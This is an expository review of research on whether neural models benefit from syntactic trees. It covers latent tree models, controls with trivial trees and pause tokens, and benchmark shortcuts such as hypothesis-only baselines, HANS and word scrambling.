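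ST-Gumbel's trees were more varied but had some regular patterns. It grouped the first two words of a sentence in 77.4% of its parses, compared with about 50% for random and balanced trees and 27.7% for SPINN. This gives a real phrase when a sentence starts with "The grammar", but not in "Kings frequently founded orders that can still be found today". It grouped the last two tokens about as often, and the last token is usually a full stop. Williams and colleagues think some unknown bias in the model's design causes this.

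It also tended to join a negation to the next word, doing so about 67% of the time, against 34% for random trees and 50% for balanced ones. This grouping is reasonable in "It's not predictable", but in "He is not at all sure" it produces "not at", which has no clear meaning. The model showed no steady pattern with articles and prepositions. It built "discussed the" in one sentence and "the students acted with", which fails the question test for constituents, in another.

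ST-Gumbel's trees were almost as shallow as balanced ones, while the Stanford Parser's had an average depth of 5.7. ST-Gumbel gave almost no probability to merges that would make a tree deep and chose fairly evenly among the rest. Williams and colleagues suggest that the shorter paths may have made the model easier to train.

### Could the trees follow a different grammar?

Defenders of latent trees can reply that these models were not trained to reproduce the Penn Treebank. Yogatama and colleagues warned that their model might not learn conventional English syntax, since they required only that its trees be valid and binary. Choi and colleagues hypothesised that the best tree for a sentence varies by task. On this view, a low F1 against the Treebank means only that the model found a different grammar that suits entailment.

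Some of the unusual groupings can be defended, so a strange phrase is weak evidence against a grammar. ST-Gumbel often joined a verb to its subject before its object, as in "he shot" from "He shot his gun at the man". Most theories of syntax group "shot his gun" instead, partly because "did so" can replace it. But Maillard and colleagues, whose model also joined subjects to verbs first, point out that combinatory categorial grammar, an established theory of syntax, allows such constituents.

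Consistency across training runs is a better test, though RL-SPINN passes it only because it learned a fixed rule. ST-Gumbel's self-F1 of 49.9 is well above the 32.6 of random trees, so its runs had something in common, but the models that learned a parser's grammar scored 71.5 and 73.2. Much of ST-Gumbel's agreement could come from its tendency to pair the first two words of a sentence and the last two. If the whole sentence counts as a constituent, two trees for a ten-word sentence that share only that constituent and those two pairs have an F1 of 33.

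The best evidence for the reply comes from *Latent Tree Learning with Differentiable Parsers* (Maillard and Clark, 2018). The paper introduces a shift-reduce model that keeps several of the best action sequences as it parses and trains on an approximate gradient instead of REINFORCE. Maillard and Clark compared it with the earlier model that scores every string of words, which they changed to use one tree at a time. They trained each model, with 100-dimensional vectors, five times on SNLI and five times on the combined data. On SNLI the new model reached 83.0% accuracy, close to the 83.3% of the much larger ST-Gumbel.

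Neither model collapsed to left-branching trees, and on SNLI both were fairly consistent across runs, with a self-F1 of about 60 against 35.9 for random trees. The two designs agreed with each other almost as much, at 55.0, as one would expect if the data favoured particular trees regardless of the model's design. But on the combined data, self-F1 fell to about 46 and agreement between the designs fell to 42.6. Maillard and Clark suggest that MultiNLI's longer sentences and mixture of genres, including telephone conversations, make it harder to learn one consistent way of parsing.

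The agreement among the runs on SNLI is evidence of a shared tendency, but that tendency could be a partial preference for left-branching trees rather than a grammar. The shift-reduce model's trees had an F1 of 48.8 against left-branching trees, compared with 32.3 for random trees. Against the Stanford Parser's trees, the model's F1 was 32.8, and random trees again had 32.3.

A defender could still argue that the grammar exists but training rarely finds it. Li, Mou and Keller similarly describe training as a rugged landscape in which the syntactically correct tree is one of many places where training can stop. To test what happens when a model starts closer to that tree, they first trained ST-Gumbel's parser to imitate trees from a language model that had learned them by predicting the next word, then trained it on entailment as usual.

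The trees' F1 against the Stanford Parser's trees was 53.7, compared with 21.9 for ST-Gumbel from a random start, while accuracy on MultiNLI was slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 69.9%. Entailment training after the imitation stage raised F1 by 1.7 points, which Li, Mou and Keller count as evidence that a downstream task can help a model learn to parse. But if accuracy hardly changes when the trees change this much, training for accuracy will do little to favour one grammar over another.

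Better training did not produce a clear grammar either. Havrylov and colleagues designed a training method to help the parser, which learns more slowly than the Tree-LSTM, keep up with it. The method can update the parser several times in a row and discourages large changes in the parser's trees. Their model averaged 70.7% on MultiNLI, above ST-Gumbel's 69.5%. Its trees on entailment and sentiment were close to balanced, and two of its four MultiNLI runs collapsed to left-branching trees. The method could find a grammar, since the same model learned to parse the nested arithmetic of Nangia and Bowman's *ListOps* (2018) almost perfectly. RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel did worse on that task than an LSTM.

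The reply is still right that letting the model choose its trees helped a little. On the MultiNLI development set, SPINN-NC averaged 67.7% over its five runs and ST-Gumbel averaged 69.1%, both with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Williams and colleagues concluded that the learned trees help the model represent sentences, whether or not they resemble a parser's trees, but had no fully satisfying explanation of why. A preference for shallow trees would be enough to produce such a gain, even if the model had learned no grammar.

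These models from 2017 and 2018 were small, most of them with vectors of 100 to 300 numbers and at most a few million parameters, and sequence models pretrained on large text collections already scored well above them on sentiment. Their scores are weak evidence about current language models, but the method used to study them is still useful. The researchers compared each latent tree model with a counterpart that differed only in where its trees came from, and compared the learned trees across repeated runs and with trees built by trivial rules. Later researchers have applied the repeated-run test to newer designs. For example, *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons* (2020) reports a self-F1 of 65.7 over five runs of a model that learns trees by predicting text.

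## Replacing the trees with meaningless ones, and matching the computation

A preference for shallow trees is only a guess at why ST-Gumbel did well, because the model chose its own trees and those trees may have been useful in some other way. A more direct experiment keeps the network, task and training procedure the same but replaces the trees with ones built without regard to the words. If the score stays as high, the content of the original trees was not what raised it.

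Let *B* be the score of a baseline without trees, *S* the score of the model with real trees, and *C* the score of the control. The share of the gain that survives is

(*C* − *B*) / (*S* − *B*)

A share near 0 means that the gain depends on having the right trees. A share near 1 means that something else in the design produced the gain, and a share above 1 means that the meaningless trees did better than the real ones. If *S* − *B* is only a few tenths of a point, noise can change the share drastically.

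A fair control depends on the model. Every binary tree over *n* words has *n* − 1 compositions, so a Tree-LSTM does the same amount of computation on a trivial tree as on a binary parse tree. A syntactic language model's brackets lengthen the text, so a compute-matched control can use meaningless extra tokens instead. In both designs, each model trains from scratch on its own input and can adapt to it, so the experiment measures whether real trees help on a task, not whether a particular trained network relies on its trees.

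Scheible and Schütze (2013), in *Cutting Recursive Autoencoder Trees*, ran an early version of this test. Their network merged the neighbouring words or phrases that it could best reconstruct from the merged vector, then classified a film review as positive or negative from the average of all the vectors in the tree. It scored 77.2% with full trees and 77.7% with every merged node removed, leaving only the words. The difference is about five answers on a test set of about 1,070 sentences. With random word vectors in place of the trained ones, accuracy was 58.1% from the words alone and 77.5% with full trees. The trees therefore did contain information about sentiment, but the trained word vectors already held the same information.

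### Ten tasks with trivial trees

Shi and colleagues ran the experiment on the widest range of tasks. They trained a Tree-LSTM with a parser's trees, with latent trees from the Gumbel method, and with balanced, left-branching and right-branching trees, and compared these models with ordinary LSTMs. They averaged five runs of each. They encoded each sentence as a single vector, without attention over individual words, so that the choice of encoder would matter as much as possible.

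The table gives results on six tasks for the encoders that read the sentence in both directions. "Relation" means naming the relation between two marked nouns, for example that a kitchen is part of an apartment. "Conjunction" means identifying the kind of connecting phrase that originally joined two sentences, and "copying" means reproducing the input. The first three columns are accuracy and the last three are BLEU.

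| Encoder | Relation | SNLI | Conjunction | Paraphrase | Translation | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no tree | 67.4 | 82.8 | 53.3 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 67.0 |
| Parser's trees | 68.6 | 82.8 | 53.4 | 20.4 | 22.2 | 72.9 |
| Latent trees | 69.2 | 82.9 | 53.7 | 20.5 | 22.3 | 75.3 |
| Balanced | 69.6 | 82.6 | 54.0 | 20.5 | 22.3 | 76.0 |
| Left-branching | 67.7 | 82.8 | 53.3 | 20.6 | 21.6 | 72.9 |
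| Right-branching | 68.7 | 82.8 | 53.5 | 20.9 | 23.1 | 80.4 |

On the other four tasks, which classify news stories, product reviews and encyclopedia entries, all five kinds of tree scored within a point of each other. Over the ten tasks, balanced trees beat the parser's trees on seven, tied on one and lost on two, both times by 0.2 points. Most of these gaps are too small to be meaningful on their own, and Shi and colleagues give no standard deviations for them. The larger gaps favour the trivial trees. In translation, the parser's trees gained 0.9 BLEU over the LSTM and right-branching trees gained 1.8, so replacing the parser's trees with right-branching ones doubled the gain.

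Trees of some kind did help on several tasks, and extra parameters don't fully explain the gains. A left-branching Tree-LSTM on top of a leaf LSTM is in effect one LSTM stacked on another. It has as many parameters as the other tree encoders, yet it scored lower than the balanced trees on most tasks. Without the leaf LSTM, the parser's trees scored slightly higher than balanced trees on two tasks (52.4 against 52.1 on conjunctions, and 49.4 against 49.1 on five-star reviews), but with it, the balanced trees scored higher on both.

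Williams and colleagues had already found that models did about as well on entailment with balanced or random trees as with a parser's trees, and Shi and colleagues extended the result to translation and classification.

Random trees are a useful control because they can lower accuracy on tasks that need good trees. On ListOps, where the brackets determine the answer, *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* (2023) reports 70.6% accuracy with random trees and 99.9% with the correct ones. Random trees also did worse on a stress test for sentence length built from MultiNLI, at 61.4% against 66.6%. On MultiNLI itself, a network with random trees reached 72.2%, against 72.6% for a latent tree model, so good trees seem to matter little on ordinary test sets.

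### Path length

Shi and colleagues looked for something that balanced and right-branching trees share, and settled on the distance between the important words and the sentence vector. For right-branching trees they point to the left-to-right decoder, which needs the first words of the source most. To check which words the encoders actually relied on, they computed a saliency score for each word, the total size of the derivatives of the sentence vector *s* with respect to the word's vector *w*:

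*J*(*s*, *w*) = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> |∂*s*<sub>i</sub> / ∂*w*<sub>j</sub>|

A high saliency score means that a small change to a word moves the sentence vector a lot. In translation and copying, right-branching and balanced encoders responded most to the early words. The bidirectional LSTM and the left-branching encoder also gave a lot of weight to the last words, which are closest to the top of a left-branching tree. The pattern was stable, with average correlations above 0.92 between the scores of different training runs.

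Saliency is fairly weak evidence for the explanation, since a word only a few steps from the sentence vector will nearly always have a large derivative. The depth experiment is better evidence. Shi and colleagues built random trees by splitting the sentence repeatedly, each time dividing the group in half with probability ρ and otherwise cutting off only the last word. Setting ρ to 0 gives a left-branching tree, and setting it to 1 gives a balanced one. In a 32-word sentence, which is close to the average length in their translation data, words average 16.5 steps from the top of the left-branching tree, while every word is 5 steps from the top of the balanced one.

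As ρ rose and the trees got shallower, scores generally rose on all three tasks (relations, translation and copying), though none of the trees was based on syntax. The experiment can't separate the effects of shallowness and balance, because ρ changes both, but both are properties of the tree's shape, and neither depends on where the phrases are. Balanced trees' lead over the LSTM also grew with sentence length, which fits the small differences on SNLI and paraphrasing, where sentences average 10 or 11 words.

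If short paths explain the gain, a network might get them without a tree. Shi and colleagues tested this by adding self-attentive pooling, which takes a weighted average of all the network's states, so that every word is one step from the sentence vector. On relations, pooling raised the plain bidirectional LSTM's score from 67.4% to 72.5%, above every tree encoder without pooling and level with the balanced tree with pooling. On copying, it lowered the LSTM's score from 67.0 to 60.4, probably because averaging loses information that the decoder needs. Path length therefore accounts for a good part of the gain on some tasks, but pooling can't replace a tree on every task.

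### Whether the network can tell the difference

These results could also mean that syntax is useful but the Tree-LSTM is bad at using it. Its memory cell can carry a word's content almost unchanged through many merges, so the order of merging may hardly affect the representation at the root.

Opper, Prokhorov and Siddharth (2023), in *StrAE*, built a network without that escape route. It composes a sentence up a tree into one vector, then decomposes that vector back down to the words. On the way down, each node receives input only from its parent, so all information about the sentence has to pass through the vector at the top. Their most effective training objective pulls each node's upward and downward vectors together and pushes them away from those of all other nodes, so it covers phrases as well as words. They trained on about 10 million tokens of Wikipedia with three kinds of tree (a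 parser's, balanced and right-branching) and tested the resulting vectors on word similarity, sentence similarity and two classification tasks.

With this network, the parser's trees clearly beat the trivial ones. With the Tree-LSTM, trained on the same data, the two kinds of trees gave different results only on the word-level tests. Shi and colleagues' result is therefore partly due to their use of Tree-LSTMs, and it doesn't prove that syntax is useless for these tasks.

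A good score from the stricter network does not necessarily mean that its trees are syntactic. Opper and colleagues also trained a version that builds its own trees by merging the most similar neighbours. It averaged 45.1 over the nine tests, compared with 46.2 with the parser's trees and 39.1 for the better of two bidirectional LSTMs. They write that its trees don't resemble syntax as people understand it. So the network kept most of its gain over the LSTM with trees that a linguist would reject, even though it was sensitive to the trees it used.

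### Trees on the output side

In all of these experiments the tree organises the input. *A Tree-based Decoder for Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2018) uses the tree on the output instead, so the model has to generate it while translating. One recurrent network expands the tree from the top by choosing grammar rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase, a verb phrase and punctuation". When it reaches the lowest level of a branch, a second network writes the words there, and then the first network continues. Because the rules come from whatever trees are in the training data, the same decoder can learn parse trees or balanced trees that repeatedly halve the sentence.

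The decoder scored higher with balanced trees than with parse trees on all three language pairs. On Japanese–English translation, an ordinary sequence model scored 21.1 BLEU, the decoder with parse trees 21.6 and the decoder with balanced trees 23.1. On German–English, the scores in the same order were 32.3, 31.9 and 32.7. On Oromo–English, which had 6,500 training sentences, they were 10.9, 11.4 and 13.1, averaged over six runs with standard deviations of about 0.6.

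Part of that lead comes from extra training data. Wang, Pham and colleagues made two slightly different balanced trees for each sentence and trained on both, which doubled the training set and, by their account, raised scores slightly. They also suggest that parse trees might be hard to generate because two sentences of the same length can have parse trees of very different depth, so the number of steps varies and the model finds it harder to plan. Balanced trees would then be easier to produce because their shape is regular, whether or not that shape expresses anything about the sentence. The model's translations with parse trees did miss the reference length more often.

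One of their baselines came close to a compute-matched control. They took an existing system that writes a grammatical tag before each word of the translation and ran it again with every tag replaced by the same blank. On German–English, the blank tags scored 33.1, slightly above the real tags at 32.8 and well above no tags at 32.3. On Japanese–English, the real tags were ahead by 1.1 points, and most of the gain disappeared with the blanks. Because the swap had opposite effects on the two language pairs, the question shouldn't be settled on one dataset.

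### Brackets that carry no structure

This kind of control matters more for syntactic language models, because their trees can triple the length of the text. Zhao and colleagues trained their trivial-tree models for this reason. Besides causing the large drop on the syntactic generalisation (SG) suites, the trivial trees raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 20.0 with real trees to 21.2 with right-branching trees and 21.9 with left-branching ones.

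Both trivial-tree models also scored well below the plain transformer on the grammar suites. Left-branching trees put every opening bracket before the first word, so the model has to fix the sentence's length before generating any words. These controls show that not all brackets improve scores, but because they made the model worse, they can't show how much of the gain harmless extra computation would have produced.

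A neutral filler suits that purpose better. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, trained language models on text with a special pause token inserted at random. The training loss skips positions where the next token is a pause, so the model isn't trained to predict pauses and just gets extra positions at which to compute.

Wang, Tu and colleagues used pause tokens as the main control in their October 2026 study. They trained transformers from scratch in twelve configurations, one on plain text and eleven with different ways of writing or attending to a parser's trees, and added two pause-token controls. The table shows the most relevant formats, with □ for a pause. Each closing bracket repeats its phrase's label, S for a sentence and VP for a verb phrase.

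| Format | Example | Length against plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Cats chase mice | 1 |
| Tree | (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S) | about 2.4 |
| TGTree | (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) VP) S) S) | about 3.2 |
| Shuffled tree | (S VP) Cats (VP chase S) mice | about 2.4 |
| Pause-1 | Cats □ chase □ mice □ | 2 |
| Pause-2 | Cats □ □ chase □ □ mice □ □ | 3 |

The shuffled format keeps the words in order but scrambles the brackets among them, so the model gets the same tokens without a usable tree. The results below are for models with 100 million parameters trained on BBC news. Summarisation is scored by ROUGE, and BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

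| Model (100M) | Summarisation | BoolQ | SG | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.02 | 66.70 | 69.80 | 70.77 |
| Tree | 22.84 | 68.07 | 81.40 | 80.95 |
| Shuffled tree | 21.56 | 68.08 | 76.56 | 67.77 |
| Pause-1 | 22.38 | 62.04 | 75.11 | 70.85 |
| Pause-2 | 22.25 | 65.70 | 76.97 | 72.59 |

On BoolQ, the model with shuffled brackets kept all of the tree model's 1.4-point gain over the plain-text model. But BoolQ is a noisy test, and Pause-2's score had a standard deviation of 3.45 points over five rounds of fine-tuning (further training on each task). On summarisation, the shuffled model scored below the plain-text model, while Pause-1 kept about 44% of the tree model's gain.

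By contrast, on BLiMP, the test of minimal pairs, Tree gained ten points over plain text, while Pause-2 gained less than two and the shuffled model lost three. Some of the shuffled model's drop may have occurred because Wang, Tu and colleagues trained it on bracketed text but tested it on plain sentences, a format it had not seen. The pause models did not have this mismatch, and they still finished eight to ten points behind Tree. On the SG suites, every control kept about half of the gain or more, so even scores on a grammar test can rise without meaningful trees.

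### The comparison at one billion parameters

In the largest experiment, Wang, Tu and colleagues trained five one-billion-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They tested the models on eleven multiple-choice tasks covering common sense, science, general knowledge and reading. The first column of scores shows the average accuracy over the eleven tasks.

| Model (1B) | Eleven tasks | SG | BLiMP |
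|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.20 | 88.01 | 79.65 |
| Tree | 53.56 | 89.95 | 81.79 |
| TGTree | 55.88 | 89.00 | 80.98 |
| Pause-1 | 55.17 | 86.54 | 80.83 |
| Pause-2 | 55.80 | 86.59 | 80.36 |

TGTree gained 2.68 points over plain text alone, and its lead was statistically significant on five of the eleven tasks. Pause-2, which has no tree, gained 2.60 points, or 97% as much. TGTree was significantly better than Pause-2 on BoolQ, by 4.2 points, and significantly worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, by 0.9 points. The other nine tasks showed no significant difference. Without BoolQ, Pause-2 is ahead by 0.3 points.

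Wang, Tu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a partly different set of ten tasks. TGTree led by 0.26 points, with a 95% interval from −0.68 to 1.20. That interval is consistent with a small benefit from real trees, but not with one as large as the gain over plain text.

Unlike the pause models, the tree models also received a parser's analysis of every question and candidate answer as part of their input. If structure had helped much on these tasks, the benefit would have had a good chance of appearing here.

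The simpler Tree format shows how much the gains depend on details that have little to do with syntax. It encodes the same trees as TGTree but uses one closing bracket per phrase instead of two. Even so, it gained only 0.36 points over plain text and dropped more than seven points on HellaSwag. Tree also scored highest on both grammar tests but next to last on the eleven tasks.

### Grammar scores and task scores come apart

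The pause tokens raised the task average by 2.6 points and lowered the SG score by 1.4. Models that restrict attention show the reverse. In one configuration from Wang, Tu and colleagues, a closing bracket can attend only to the phrase it closes, and later words can attend to that bracket's summary of the phrase but not to the words inside it. This forces the transformer to compose phrases in tree order. At 500 million parameters, the model scored 83.3 on BLiMP, eleven points above the plain-text model, but it scored five points below that model on BoolQ and 2.4 points below it on summarisation.

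Zhao and colleagues had found the same split between grammar scores and summarisation in a smaller study. Of the eighteen models in their main comparison, the one with the best SG score, 82.4, also hid the contents of finished phrases. It averaged 16.0 on summarisation, 2.8 points below the plain transformer, which did far worse on the grammar suites. A summary depends on specific names and details from the article, and hiding the words makes them harder to retrieve.

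Task accuracy can therefore rise without any improvement in a model's grammar, or fall while its grammar improves. Determining whether a model has gained syntactic knowledge requires testing syntax directly, because the average over eleven downstream tasks barely reflects that knowledge.

The evidence for gains on the grammar tests is weaker than it looks in the tables. Wang, Tu and colleagues pretrained each model once. They repeated only the fine-tuning for summarisation and BoolQ, and computed confidence intervals for the downstream tasks but not for the grammar tests. In an earlier run, a 500-million-parameter Tree model trained on an older version of the BBC data, full of duplicate articles, scored 63.1 on SG, below the 71.1 of its plain counterpart. The same design trained on the cleaned data scored 83.4, against 80.9 for plain text. Given swings of that size, TGTree's 2.4-point lead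 over Pause-2 at one billion parameters is suggestive at best. TGTree also did worse than both Pause-2 and plain text on the suites for subject–verb agreement. The BLiMP advantage of the tree models is more dependable because it appeared at all three sizes, although at one billion parameters it shrank to 0.6 points over Pause-2.

In summarisation, Pause-1 kept 44% of Tree's gain at 100 million parameters and 67% at 500 million, and at one billion nearly all of TGTree's gain on the multiple-choice tasks remained. These results do not establish that trees matter less as models grow, because the training data changed at each step (the 100-million models saw the duplicated articles) and the tasks changed at the last one. Wang, Tu and colleagues say that comparisons between their settings do not isolate the effect of scale.

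The controls also match token counts but not exact computation. In the 500-million experiment, Tree processed 1.23 times as many positions as Pause-1, and TGTree 1.06 times as many as Pause-2. The learning rate and batch size also differ, because a formula based on the number of training tokens set them. If extra positions help, the mismatch favours the trees, which makes the downstream tie with Pause-2 stronger evidence against a benefit from the trees. The study covers only English, and Wang, Tu and colleagues did not measure how parser errors affected the results.

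Because a parser supplied the trees, the study cannot show whether a model would find structure by itself, but its results limit what could be concluded from the downstream score of a model that did. If a billion-parameter model induced exactly the parser's trees and used them as well as TGTree does, it would average about 55.9 on the eleven tasks, a tenth of a point from a model trained on text and pauses.

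## Whether the benchmarks need hierarchical structure at all

Trees may have added so little to these downstream scores because a model can answer most of the questions without grouping words into phrases. To check a benchmark for this problem, researchers remove something the answer should depend on, such as word order or one of the two sentences, and measure how far accuracy falls. They also write new test items on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

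### Answering from half of the pair

An entailment item has a premise, the first sentence, and a hypothesis, the second. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing, and always choosing the most common label scores 34.3% on SNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs, so it cannot build a tree. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI. The LSTM that Williams and colleagues trained on both sentences scored 82.6% on SNLI, so a model can achieve about two thirds of that LSTM's gain over guessing without seeing the premise or building phrases.

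The cues come from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Workers could quickly write a contradiction by adding "nobody" or "no", or a neutral sentence by adding a purpose or reason. For entailments, they often replaced a specific word with a general one. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, since they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a sentence entailed by two dogs running through a field. Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment in the finished corpus. Length was also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral.

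*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a bidirectional LSTM on ten datasets, giving it only the hypothesis. The model beat always guessing the most common label on six datasets and did no better on the other four, so how well a model can do without the premise varies a great deal between datasets. It reached 69.0% on SNLI. On a dataset about the roles people play in events, it scored 86.6%, six points above the best published result for a model given both sentences.

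Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their classifier had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which it had not. ESIM, a strong LSTM-based model, scored 92.6% on the easy items and 71.3% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap is consistent with that, but items with cues may be easier even for a model that uses both sentences properly. ESIM's score on the hard items also suggests that it made considerable use of the premise.

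### Word overlap and HANS

Some shortcuts use both the premise and the hypothesis. In 2,158 of MultiNLI's training pairs, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis and the label is entailment. Only 261 pairs have the same overlap and a different label, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis will be right about 89% of the time. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether models had learned this rule and two narrower versions of it.

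| Shortcut: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| an unbroken string of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| a constituent of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

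In the first item, every word of "The doctor paid the actor" appears in the premise, so the overlap rule predicts "entailment". But "by the actor" names the payer, so the premise entails "The actor paid the doctor" instead. That sentence contains the same words as the hypothesis, so a model that ignores word order must give both the same label and get one wrong. The doctor might also have paid the actor on another occasion, which would make the hypothesis neutral rather than contradictory. HANS doesn't distinguish the two, because it labels only whether the hypothesis follows.

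A model could get the first item right without a tree by swapping the two nouns whenever "was" comes before the verb and "by" comes after it. The second item is harder to solve with a flat rule, because the model has to attach "near the actor" to "the doctor" to see who danced. In the third item, even a correct tree is not enough, since "the artist slept" is a constituent of the premise. The model also has to know that a clause after "if" is not asserted to be true.

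HANS has 30,000 items made from templates, and the hypothesis follows from the premise in half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, and all four answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT scored 84.1% on MultiNLI but 0% on the passive items like the one about the doctor. SPINN, which received a parser's trees, had the lowest MultiNLI score of the four, at 67.0%. It did best of the four on false hypotheses that are unbroken strings of words from the premise, but still got only about 6% of these right. Three linguists who had not seen HANS before scored 97%. Crowd workers averaged 76% and did about equally well on both labels, so they were not simply following the overlap rule.

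When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MultiNLI training set, enlarging it by about 8%, all of the four models except the bag-of-words one did very well on HANS. BERT's MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, even though its treatment of word order had changed greatly. Part of the improvement on HANS came from learning the templates, however. BERT scored 0% on passives that entailed their hypotheses when the only passives in the added data were ones that did not.

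Recent work with BERT shows the same pattern. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS items where the hypothesis shares words with the premise but does not follow from it. Training BERT to discount shortcuts found by an automatic search raised the HANS score to 54.3% and lowered the MultiNLI score by only 0.9 points.

There is less evidence on newer models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, scored 52.3% on HANS after seeing a few examples, barely above chance. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that large language models tended to do worse on inference about metaphors when the two sentences shared fewer words. Neither result shows how the strongest current models would do. HANS has also been public since 2019, so a high score from one of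 them could partly reflect having seen the items in training.

### Scrambling the words

Trees depend on word order, so a model that answers equally well when the words are scrambled probably doesn't need a tree to answer. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) trained models on normal entailment data, then scrambled each test pair in 100 different ways so that no word stayed in its original position. For example, "There are boats close to bars and restaurants" became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats".

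Their best-known figure is that RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, gave the right label to at least one of 100 scrambled versions for 98.7% of MultiNLI pairs. A model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts, so this figure means little by itself. It is more informative that, for pairs RoBERTa had labelled correctly in normal order, it also gave the right label to 70.7% of the scrambled versions. Together with its results on the other pairs, this implies an accuracy of about 67% on scrambled text, compared with 90.6% on normal text. Scrambling lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, but RoBERTa still labelled most of the scrambled text correctly.

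Two experts scored 58% and 38% on 200 scrambled pairs, though the comparison favours the model because Sinha and colleagues used only pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. They also retrained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled sentences. This lowered the 98.7% figure (98.4% in this experiment) to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal sentences went from 90.5% to 90.8%. As with HANS, two models that treat word order very differently scored almost the same on the benchmark.

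The models in that study had still learned from text in normal order. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, scrambled the words within each sentence of the pretraining text, 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. They trained RoBERTa to fill in hidden words in this text, then fine-tuned it on downstream tasks written in normal order. The resulting model scored on average only 3.3 points below one pretrained on normal text. On MultiNLI, it scored 82.6%, compared with 86.1% for the normal model. A model pretrained on words drawn at random according to their frequency scored 18 points below the normal model on average. Most of the benefit of pretraining therefore came from learning which words occur together.

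A model pretrained on scrambled text could have learned whatever it needed about word order from fine-tuning on normal text. Sinha and colleagues tested this by scrambling the fine-tuning text too. Models could still score above 80% on MultiNLI and two-way sentiment classification, but scores dropped noticeably on most tasks, especially PAWS, where the model must decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing.

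The difference was much larger on a direct test of grammar. On Wikipedia sentences with another noun between the subject and its verb, the normal model scored 91.2% at choosing the correct verb form and the scrambled model scored 59.0%, where chance is 50%. Pretraining on scrambled text lowered scores by about 32 points on subject-verb agreement and about three on the downstream tasks.

### Replies to the scrambling studies

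One reply is that these models had not lost word order completely. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) trained a simple classifier to predict, from the models' states, which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80.4% of the time for the normal model, 71.8% for the scrambled one, and 50.2% for a model with no information about word positions.

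Ravishankar and colleagues traced part of this to how the text was scrambled. RoBERTa splits rare words into pieces, and the earlier study scrambled the words before splitting them. The pieces of each word therefore stayed together in the right order, which taught the model that neighbouring positions matter. In short sentences, neighbouring words also often ended up next to each other again by chance. The scrambled text thus still contained some information about order, so the 3.3-point gap may understate how much order contributes.

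They also found tasks where order matters more. On two tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder set of language-understanding tests, the scrambled model lost only 1.75 points on average, but on a second group it lost 8.1. The second group included questions such as who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", which cannot be answered from the words alone because Sid and Mark are equally likely to explain things. It also included BoolQ, where the loss was 5.2 points. BoolQ was the only one of eleven tasks on which real trees clearly beat pause tokens in the study by Wang, Tu and colleagues. That is at least consistent with structure helping where a task needs it. But a task can need word order without needing a tree, since a plain LSTM is sensitive to order too.

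A different reply is that a model may rebuild the sentence from its scrambled words. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) found that scrambling lowered scores on nearly all of the tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, but the drop was small or disappeared when a language model first put the words into their most likely order. Good performance on scrambled text therefore does not prove that a model ignores structure, though it does suggest that word order in these benchmarks seldom adds much that the words do not already imply. Rebuilding fails for "doctor", "actor" and "paid", because knowing which sentences are likely cannot reveal who paid whom.

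Current models can also recover meaning from scrambled text. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) scrambled the characters in 3,543 fixed expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Large language models often explained the expressions correctly but could not restore their order. Order can be essential for predicting words, though. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), full scrambling reduced the word-prediction accuracy of two multilingual models to nearly zero in every language tested. The paper notes that scrambling also makes the text ill-formed, so the drop cannot be attributed to lost order alone.

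### Newer benchmarks

Most recent benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, where hiding the question is the equivalent of hiding the premise. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to pick the right answer from the choices alone.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from choices alone |
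|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |

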